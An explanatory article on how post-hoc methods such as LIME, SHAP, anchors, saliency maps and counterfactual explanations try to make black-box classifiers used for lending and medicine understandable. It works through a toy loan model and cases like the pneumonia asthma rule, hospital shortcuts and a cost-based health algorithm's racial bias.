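# Explaining black-box neural networks that make decisions about people, and whether counterfactual explanations make those decisions understandable

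## Why is a black-box classifier hard to trust with decisions about people?

A black-box model is a computer model whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they can't tell how it reached a given output because its workings are secret, too complex, or both. Lenders use such models to decide who gets credit, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to estimate which patients are in danger. Many are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations. A computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the chain until the outputs match a set of past cases. The resulting model's outputs are often accurate but come without an explanation.

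Researchers in explainable AI build methods that produce post-hoc explanations, which account for a decision after it is made, without changing the model. One popular kind, the counterfactual explanation, states how the input would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise, such as "you would have been approved if your income had been higher". The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe it as the standard approach in machine learning to helping people understand decisions about them. Whether it does help depends partly on what is wrong with a decision that comes without reasons, and some philosophers think little is wrong with such a decision if the model is good enough.

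### One applicant and two models

Take a lender that looks at two facts about each applicant, yearly income and bank balance, both in thousands of dollars. Each of these is a feature, meaning one measured input to the model. The lender computes

score = 0.08 × income + 0.25 × balance − 6

and approves the loan if the score is zero or above. Zero is the threshold. A model like this one, which takes facts about a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels (here "approve" or "refuse"), is a classifier. An applicant with an income of 50 and a balance of 4 gets 4 + 1 − 6 = −1, and the lender refuses.

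The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches from one label to the other. On a chart of income against balance, this lender's boundary is a straight line. For people with a balance of 4 it lies at an income of 62.5, and for people with an income of 50 it lies at a balance of 8. The two weights in the formula also explain the decision. An extra thousand dollars of income adds 0.08 to anyone's score and an extra thousand in the bank adds 0.25, so the applicant can work out by hand why the total fell one point short.

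A neural network puts a hidden layer between the features and the score. Each unit in that layer computes its own weighted sum and passes the sum on if it is positive; otherwise it passes on zero. Here is an invented network with two hidden units:

first unit = 0.08 × income + 0.25 × balance − 4, or zero if that is negative

second unit = 0.1 × income − 0.5 × balance − 2, or zero if that is negative

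score = 2 × first unit − second unit − 2

For the same applicant, both units come to 1, so the score is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, and the lender refuses again. But the effect of income now varies between applicants. For this applicant, an extra thousand dollars of income raises the score by 0.06, because the first unit adds 0.16 and the second subtracts 0.1. For somebody with the same income and a balance of 8, the second unit is at zero, so the extra thousand adds the full 0.16. For somebody with an income of 40 and a balance of 1, the first unit is at zero, so earning more lowers the score. You therefore can't read the effect of income from any single weight in the network. The boundary is also no longer a straight line, because it bends wherever a unit switches on or off.

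A patient reader can still work all this out for a network with two units. But DenseNet-121, which researchers often use to read X-rays, has about eight million weights, and its inputs are the brightness values of single pixels, which mean nothing on their own.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

A model can be opaque for reasons other than complexity. In the 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. A company or a state may keep the model secret. The people affected may lack the training to understand the code, even if they can see it. Or the model may work at a scale and in a way that human reasoning cannot follow, so that even the lender's own engineers cannot understand it. The two-feature formula above is simple, but it is still a black box to an applicant who has received only a letter of refusal.

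Explanation methods directly address only the opacity that comes from a model's scale. They replace millions of weights with a short account that leaves out nearly everything. Secrecy is the lender's choice, and the lender can end it by publishing the formula. A counterfactual reveals one fact about the decision boundary while the formula stays private, which is part of its appeal to companies, but the company also controls which fact is revealed. Plain wording helps applicants who lack expertise, and so does having a trained person at their side, though an explanation method can't provide that person.

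The philosopher Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, instead classifies opacity by who cannot find out the reason for a decision. Opacity is "shallow" if the bank could find out the reason but the customer cannot. It is "standard" if the bank's analysts do not know either, and "deep" if no analyst could possibly know. Müller also argues that someone who asks why their credit card application failed wants more than the causes of the refusal. They want reasons that justify it. The arithmetic of the two-unit network is a complete causal account of the applicant's −1, but it does not show whether a lender ought to mark people down for having a high income and a small balance.

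### High scores, bad decisions

Developers normally test a classifier by training it on one part of their data and measuring how well it does on the rest. Huang and Grote say that for this to be good evidence, the test set must be large enough and must come from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on. In medicine the usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Three well-known models scored respectably on such measures but were unsafe or unfair.

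**A shifted population.** *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a weighted sum much like the lender's formula. A third system was less accurate than the networks but consisted of rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia.

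Pneumonia patients with asthma really were less likely to die than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Test patients came from the same hospitals and showed the same pattern, so a model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk would have scored better on the test. But the project planned to use the model to decide whom to admit. If hospitals had sent asthmatic patients home as "low risk", those patients would have lost the intensive care that lowered their risk, so using the model would itself have caused the pattern to shift.

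Nobody saw the asthma rule in the neural network itself, although people often retell this as a story about a network that endangered patients. The team reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned the rule, the network must have learned it too. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they shelved the networks because they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained. Perhaps pregnancy also looked protective. They went ahead with logistic regression, which had the same fault, because they could correct it by changing one weight by hand. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to 14,199 of the patients, they found the asthma pattern again, and also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to reduce risk, two suspicious patterns that the original project had missed. Newer systems can have the same kind of problem.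 In intensive care for brain injury, deaths can follow from a decision to withdraw life support, and *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* warns that a model fitted to past deaths may therefore reproduce past decisions to stop treatment.

A more ordinary shift occurs when a model is used at another hospital. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* reports that the accuracy of one brain-haemorrhage model fell from 0.79 to 0.65 on outside data, and cites a review of deep learning in radiology in which 81% of the studies reported a decline. The doctors in the haemorrhage study still did better with the weakened model than without it, so a model can still be useful after a drop of this size. But the original figure is a poor guide to how accurate the model will be elsewhere, and researchers often don't check.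 According to *Beyond the Black Box*, a review of AI in neurosurgery, only 16.7% of the studies on diseases of the brain's blood vessels tested their models on independent data.

A classifier can learn a shortcut in its training data that doesn't work on data from elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from two of them, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana.

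The likely cause was the mix of patients. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH, so a network that could tell the hospitals apart could predict pneumonia fairly well from that alone. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two. They then ranked the images for pneumonia by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861, which is higher than the pneumonia network's result in Indiana. To test the idea, they built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it scored higher on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. The team could not rule out that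 other differences between the hospitals also played a part.

Two years later, the same problem appeared in a more extreme form with COVID-19. Several groups had trained networks on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so the networks could use any difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on images from outside sources. Using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the output, they traced some of the problem to the small markers that show which side of the body is which. To test this, they swapped the markers between positive and negative images, and found that this changed the networks' output significantly more than swapping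 random patches of the same size.

Shortcuts remain a problem. In March 2026, ICT&health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts* (2026) reported on a study of more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. The models predict a tumour's biomarkers, which normally require a laboratory test, from microscope images. Many of them appear to use features that tend to accompany the biomarker rather than signs of the biomarker itself. In a University of Warwick statement, lead author Fayyaz Minhas compared this to judging a restaurant by the queue outside. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Cancer Pathology Tools Risk Unreliable Diagnoses Due to Shortcut Learning* (2026), lists a plausible risk but no reported harm so far.

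In the third case, the model predicted its target very well, but its makers had chosen the target badly. American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial software to pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the inputs, scores and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

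The software did not use race as an input. It predicted cost as a stand-in for need, and did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate their need. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a corrected list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

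Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected only a little of the racial disparity. The enrolled group was 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients with similar scores at random. Changing what the model predicted had a much larger effect. When the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data, the top-scoring group was 14.1% Black if the model predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

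The developers' mistake was in what they chose to have the model predict, and explanations of its scores might not have exposed it. An accurate explanation of any one patient's score would probably have listed past spending, diagnoses and medications. All of those do predict cost, so a doctor who read the list would have had little cause for alarm.

### The case for relying on the record

There is a serious argument that none of this calls for explanations. People establish that something is reliable by looking at its results over many cases, which are visible from outside. If the record is long enough and the conditions of use match the conditions of testing, the record justifies relying on the model, and knowing its inner workings adds nothing to the justification. Huang and Grote give this reasoning in their account of how developers establish reliability, and cite the philosopher Duede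 (2023) for the conclusion that opacity then becomes irrelevant. Medicine has long worked this way; doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anybody found out how it acts.

On this view, the failures above show inadequate testing, and the remedy is better testing. Zech and colleagues found the hospital shortcut using images from a third hospital, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with health records. Neither team needed an explanation of any single decision. Some philosophers therefore treat explanations as a sanity check at most, and would rather developers clean their data or add automatic warnings for cases unlike those in training.

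A loan officer cannot observe the brain processes that led them to refuse an application, and the reasons they give may be tidied up afterwards. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding more of a machine is a double standard. Müller, who takes the demand for justification seriously, grants that humans are not very good at explaining themselves. If the double standard leads a bank to replace an accurate opaque model with less accurate officers, more applicants get the wrong answer, and the officers are opaque too. Other critics add that a right to explanation would require more openness from institutions than service companies, public agencies and even good scientific practice achieve. Grote himself, in earlier work with Paulo (2025), favoured having independent bodies establish that a model is safe, as in medicine, with the public relying on their verdict.

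A model's record on fresh and varied cases is the best evidence of whether a lender should use it at all, and an explanation of one decision is a poor substitute. But that record may not reveal a fault. People noticed the asthma rule because they could read it, and a model using it would have scored well in tests on patients from the same hospitals. Outside data do not fully solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network can recognise a patient's sex and positioning as easily in new hospitals as in old ones, so a model that relies on such cues can pass an outside test while still taking a shortcut. The cost-predicting software also had a good record, but its performance was measured in dollars. Lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so wrongful refusals, the errors that matter most to applicants, hardly show up in the record.

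The argument about double standards is also weaker than it first appears. As Müller notes, people expect some justification from each other, and they expect more as the stakes rise; courts have elaborate rules about it. Holding machines to the same standard as humans would then mean that a bank owes an applicant roughly the justification a conscientious loan officer would have given. An applicant can check even an officer's tidied-up reason ("your balance is too low") against a bank statement, and can argue with it.

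### What the record leaves out for one person

Suppose a lender's classifier really is right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 decisions, about 50 are wrong. Each of the 1,000 people can learn from the accuracy rate that their decision has a one in twenty chance of being wrong, but not whether it is one of the 50.

Huang and Grote give the example of an invented patient, Yaojun, who is vegan. A hospital's well-tested model rates Yaojun as likely to develop chronic fatigue. This is generally sensible, because vegan diets tend to be low in iron and a lack of iron leads to fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern that makes the model accurate for most vegans does not hold for this patient. To object, Yaojun needs to know that the prediction was based on diet, and the 95% figure does not include that information.

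The errors also fall unevenly. An overall score is an average, so it can stay high while a model does badly on the people with the most to lose. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (March 2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models that predict whether a hospital patient will die. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI models struggle to detect patient deterioration*, the models failed to recognise 66% of the cases with critically abnormal vital signs and other marks of severe decline.

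Sometimes a decision is wrong because of an error in the applicant's data, not a fault in the model. Suppose the refused applicant's balance of 4 is an old entry and the true figure is 9. The correct score is then 4 + 2.25 − 6 = 0.25, and the lender should have approved the loan. No audit of the classifier would find this mistake, but the applicant could spot it at once if they saw the file or were given a reason that mentioned the balance.

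Huang and Grote distinguish a model's overall reliability from the correctness of a single decision by who has the burden of proof. Developers and institutions must show that the model is reliable across everyone it judges, and ordinary people can fairly leave that work to experts. But when a single decision is wrong, the person affected has to detect the error and argue for a review. They can't begin to do that without some information about their own case, whether or not the law requires the institution to provide it.

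## What do explanation methods promise, and how do they work?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which made counterfactuals popular, lists three reasons a refused applicant may want information about their own case: to understand why they were refused, to find grounds for contesting the decision, and to learn what would bring a better result next time. In the paper's example, an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that the bank would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. The paper claims that such explanations serve all three purposes and are "easily digestible and practically useful".

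Two of these purposes, recourse and contestability, are easy to confuse. Recourse means changing one's circumstances so that a future decision is favourable. If the lender tells the applicant that a balance of 8 would have been enough, the applicant can save another four thousand dollars and apply again. Huang and Grote point out that such advice assumes that the refusal was correct and that both parties want the same thing. Contestability means having information good enough to demand that the lender reverse a decision it has already made. Someone who contests a decision suspects that it was wrong, and the lender may prefer that nobody finds any mistake. Huang and Grote ask only that the information show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review.

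The facts useful for advice also tend to differ from those useful for a complaint. "You would have got the interview if you had been white" is useless as advice because applicants can't change their race, but it is powerful as a complaint because employers mustn't take race into account. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes. Sometimes one does, for instance when it names an out-of-date balance.

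A doctor or loan officer who uses a model needs to tell its correct outputs from its wrong ones. Their reliance on the model is how often they follow its outputs, and it is appropriate when they follow the correct ones and reject the wrong ones. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imagine a model that predicts flu. An explanation shows the doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it, which the doctor can compare with their own knowledge of flu. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, claim that interpreting a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust".

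Greater trust in a model is not always appropriate. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an image network that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one because of the fretboard. They say this explanation increases trust in the network, even though the answer is wrong, because the mistake is understandable. Trusting the network more overall may be reasonable, but a user who became more willing to accept that particular answer would be worse off.

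Developers and auditors want to find faults before a model is used on anybody. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a case in which patients' ID numbers correlated with their diagnoses in both the training and test data. A model could exploit this to get an excellent test score, but the ID number would stand out in a list of the features behind a prediction. The EU's AI Act sets out duties to similar audiences. According to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), providers of high-risk systems must document how the systems work and guide professional users in interpreting the outputs. Under the same Act, organisations that use certain of these systems to help make decisions about people owe those people "clear and meaningful explanations".

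### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"). The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input, even if no simple formula describes it everywhere. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only has to run the model and never looks inside. To explain how a model classified a piece of text, LIME goes through these steps:

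1. Make many altered copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a closeness weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum that uses only a few words, say ten, and that makes the following error as small as possible:

error = sum over all copies of closeness × (model's output − weighted sum)²

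The weights in the fitted sum are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words.

For the lender's two-unit network, the copies would be applicants with slightly different incomes and balances. Both hidden units stay on for copies within five thousand dollars of the applicant's income and one thousand of their balance. In that region the network is exactly a weighted sum in which a thousand dollars of income counts for 0.06 and a thousand in the bank for 1.0, and LIME would return those weights. If the copies ranged more widely, some would fall where the second unit is off and the weights are 0.16 and 0.5. LIME would then return a blend of the two sets of weights that is wrong in both regions, and the applicant couldn't tell this from the numbers. The copies are also random, so a second run can give somewhat different weights. *Why Should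 You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's results.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the promise to developers in an experiment with people. They trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the posts they had held back for testing. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. A second version, trained without many of these words, was right on only 88.6% of the held-back posts, but on web pages about the two subjects it was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the first. They then showed explanations from both versions to online workers who were not experts in machine learning. Most of the workers correctly picked the second version as the better one, although the first had scored higher on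 the held-back posts.

In another experiment, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten of its predictions, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. The faults in both experiments were also ones that anybody could recognise once they saw them, unlike the use of cost as a stand-in for medical need.

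### SHAP: a share of the score for each feature

Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one person's score and a baseline, the average score in some comparison group.

Take any set S of features. Let v(S) be the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the values found in the comparison group. Adding feature *i* to S changes this average by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The size of the change can depend on which features are already in S, so SHAP averages it over all subsets of the other features:

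φᵢ = Σ (over all S ⊆ F∖{i}) [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature *i*, F is the set of all features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is a weight equal to the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S are added before *i*. With two features there are two orders, so each weight is one half.

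Suppose the lender's comparison group has an average income of 60 and an average balance of 8. The baseline is then 0.08 × 60 + 0.25 × 8 − 6 = 0.8. Putting in the refused applicant's income of 50 lowers this to 0, and putting in their balance of 4 lowers it further to −1. In the other order the score goes from 0.8 to −0.2 and then to −1. Either way income contributes −0.8 and balance −1.0:

0.8 − 0.8 − 1.0 = −1

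The order makes no difference here because the lender's formula is a weighted sum, but it does matter for the two-unit network. To keep the arithmetic short, we can compare the applicant with a single person who has an income of 60, a balance of 8 and a network score of 3.6. Changing the income to 50 lowers the score by 1.6 if done first and by 0.6 if done after changing the balance, so SHAP gives income the average, −1.1. Changing the balance lowers the score by 4.0 if done first and by 3.0 if done second, so SHAP gives balance −3.5. Again the numbers add up to the applicant's score: 3.6 − 1.1 − 3.5 = −1.

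Much of SHAP's appeal comes from a theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only SHAP has three properties: the numbers add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Calculating these numbers exactly requires considering every subset of features. Each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, and twenty features have more than a million, so in practice software estimates the values.

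The refused applicant can see from the numbers −0.8 and −1.0 that both features pulled their score below the average, and that the balance did slightly more. They can't see what would have got the loan. Raising a feature to its average doesn't always add back the amount SHAP gives for it, because SHAP's figures are averages that include starting points other than the applicant's own. For the lender's formula the amounts happen to match, so raising the balance to the average of 8 would add back the full 1.0. For the network, a balance of 8 would add 3.0 and not 3.5, and an income of 60 would add 0.6 and not 1.1.

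The numbers also depend on the comparison group, which the lender chooses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sum up this choice as the question "Compared to what?". If the lender had used a poorer group, with an average income of 40 and an average balance of 3, the baseline would be −2.05, income would contribute +0.8 and balance +0.25. The applicant would then be told that both features counted in their favour, even though the lender refused them. This explanation would be as correct as the one based on the original group.

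Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading these contributions as causal effects. A pay rise would probably increase the applicant's savings as well, and the −0.8 doesn't include that effect. The applicant also can't learn from either number whether 0.25 is a fair weight for a bank balance.

### Rules and lists of reasons

LIME and SHAP are feature attributions, which are explanations that give each feature a number for its contribution to the output. An anchor is a rule. For the refused applicant, it might be "the lender refuses people with an income of at most 50 and a balance of at most 7". *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines an anchor's coverage as the share of all people who fit the rule, and its precision as the share of those people who get the same decision as the applicant. The paper proves that both anchors and attributions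 can be uninformative when the model is complex.

Under the lender's formula, the highest possible score for someone who fits this rule is −0.25, so the precision is 100%. Dropping the income condition would increase the coverage but include high earners whom the lender approves, so the precision would fall. Unlike an attribution, an anchor gives the applicant some idea of how many others are in the same position. But it doesn't show the applicant how to get the loan, because people just outside the rule may also be refused. For example, somebody with an income of 50 and a balance of 7.5 would still be 0.125 short of approval.

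Reason codes are simpler still. American credit refusal letters use them to list the features that counted most, without amounts, such as "balance too low, income too low". A lender can produce them by ranking SHAP values and leaving out the numbers. The applicant can check these reasons, but can't tell whether the balance was ten dollars too low or ten thousand. The order of the list also depends on the comparison group. If the group's average income were 62 and its average balance 7, income would contribute −0.96 and balance −0.75, so income would move to the top.

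### Maps for image networks

Explanations for image networks are usually pictures, like the saliency maps that DeGrave and colleagues used on chest X-rays. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the gradient of the score for a class, such as "pneumonia", with respect to every pixel. This is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives all the gradients. The map shows the size of each gradient but not its sign, so the brightest spots mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most. For the lender's network, the gradient at the refused applicant is 0.06 for income and 1.0 for balance, the same values that LIME gives in a small neighbourhood.

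Raw gradient maps tend to look noisy, and researchers have devised many variants. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer and marks broad regions. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which produces crisp outlines. Guided GradCAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map.

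Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) suspected that researchers often chose among these methods by how good the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until all the weights were random. They also randomised individual layers on their own. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal when the weights are randomised. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly did. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost at once.

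In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. They also compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that picks out outlines without any network or training data, and the two looked strikingly similar. A developer checking such a map for faults would therefore see a sensible outline whatever the network had learned.

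Later work weakened the case for using the test to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise scores very well, because random maps don't resemble each other. They also argued that a good map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers already filter out the lake behind a fish, the lake remains irrelevant after the randomisation. When they blurred parts of the image and measured how the output changed, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effects better than plain or integrated gradients did. Results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed.

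*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that tests that cover up parts of an image can also give distorted results when they fill the gaps with a fixed value. So it is still hard to say which kind of map is best, but none of this later work supports judging a map by eye, the practice Adebayo and colleagues set out to challenge. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It shows that the problem extends beyond maps, collecting cases in which several other families of methods, including some that examine a network's internal workings, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its basic remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomised network and compare the results.

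### Why counterfactuals seemed to suit lay people

Wachter and colleagues doubted that any account of a network's inner logic could mean much to an ordinary applicant. They noted that people can hold about seven items in mind, while a modern network may have more than ten million parameters. A counterfactual avoids this problem by describing how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, without explaining how the network works.

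A second argument comes from psychology and philosophy. Tim Miller, a researcher in explainable AI, reviewed social science research on explanation in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and concluded that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened *rather than something else*. The philosopher Peter Lipton had called the event the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". A companion paper, *Explainable AI* (2017), gives the example of Mr Jones, who opens a window "because he was hot". This is a good answer if the foil is leaving the window shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioner, because being hot would be just as good a reason to do that.

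A good answer therefore picks out a difference between the fact and the foil, and can leave out every cause they share. This makes it short, and the person giving it doesn't need to know all the causes. Miller adds that complete explanations put too great a burden on the listener. A counterfactual has roughly the right form, because it takes the refusal as the fact and the approval as the foil, and names a difference that would have turned one into the other. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) makes this connection between Miller's account and the proposal of Wachter and colleagues. Researchers commonly cite Miller and the psychologist Ruth Byrne, who wrote about counterfactuals in explainable AI in 2019, for the view that such explanations match how people naturally think about cause and effect. Counterfactual reasoning about the past also starts early, somewhere between the ages of five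 and twelve according to a review that Huang and Grote cite.

This is a reasonable case for expecting counterfactuals to be easy to follow, but most of it comes from research on how people explain things to each other. It doesn't establish that somebody who follows the sentence will understand the classifier. Counterfactuals also match everyday explanation less closely than they seem to. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that existing methods usually take as the foil the closest outcome that would change the model's decision, not the one the person had in mind. The two can differ even when the only possible outcomes are approval and refusal. An applicant may be asking why the lender refused them this year when it approved them last year, or why it approved a colleague on the same salary, and "You would have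 got the loan with a balance of 8" may answer neither question.

People also read more into a counterfactual explanation than it states. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine an applicant aged 32, with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, whose bank suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. The counterfactual states neither, and whether they are true depends on the shape of a decision boundary that she can't see.

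## How is a counterfactual explanation found?

The basic method for finding a counterfactual resembles training a neural network, except that the roles are swapped. Instead of adjusting the weights to fit past cases, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust one applicant's features until the output reaches a desired value. They look for the changed case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

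Here x is the applicant's real case, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed case, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The squared term penalises the gap between those two outputs. The distance d(x, x′) grows as the changed case moves away from the real one, so it discourages needless changes. λ sets how much weight the gap gets relative to the distance, and the computer raises it in steps until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

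Under the lender's formula, the refused applicant has an income of 50, a balance of 4 and a score of −1. The desired output is 0, the threshold. In this example, only income may change, and each extra thousand dollars adds 0.05 to the distance. When λ is 1, the total is smallest if income rises by 8.6, but the score is then −0.31 and the lender would still refuse. The rise is 12.1 when λ is 10 and 12.46 when λ is 100. As λ grows, the rise approaches 12.5, the exact amount that brings the score to zero.

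Unlike a formula this simple, a network requires a search. The computer starts from random feature values, works out which small changes would lower the total, makes them, and repeats. Wachter and colleagues use ADAM, a standard routine for training networks. Such a search can get stuck. In the two-unit network, a person with an income of 40 and a balance of 1 scores −3.5, and earning slightly less would improve the score. A search over income alone that started there would cut income to 25, where the score levels off at −2 and no small change helps. An income of 117 would get the loan, and a search that started at an income of 60 would find it. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

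The applicant needn't know how the network works, but the computer still has to run it. ADAM also needs the network's gradients, which a lender can calculate but an outsider usually can't. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) lists several searches that don't need gradients. Genetic algorithms, for example, repeatedly alter and recombine candidate cases and keep the most promising. Another method searches larger and larger spheres around the applicant's data.

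Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual, however it was found, by running the changed case through the model. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, consider this an advantage over methods like LIME, which approximate the model with a simpler one that can misrepresent it.

### Why the distance measure matters

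The refused applicant could get the loan with 12.5 more income or with 4 more in the bank. Both statements are true, so the lender needs some way to decide which change is smaller. In plain dollars it is the change in balance. But people's incomes may vary much more than their balances do, in which case 12.5 more income could be the less unusual change. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's typical spread:

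d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*. It is the median distance between each person's value for that feature and the median value in the data.

If the spread is 20 for income and 2 for balance, the distance is 12.5 / 20 = 0.625 for raising income and 4 / 2 = 2.0 for raising the balance, so the explanation will be about income. If the spread of balances is 10 instead, the distance for raising the balance is only 0.4, and the explanation will be about the balance. The applicant and the formula are the same in both cases, but the other people in the data are different, and the lender decides whose data to use. As with SHAP's comparison group, this choice can determine which explanation the applicant gets.

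If the computer squares the scaled changes before adding them up to get the distance, several small changes count as closer than one large one. With spreads of 20 and 2, the nearest approved case then has 11.4 more income and 0.36 more in the bank. Adding up the changes without squaring them tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter.

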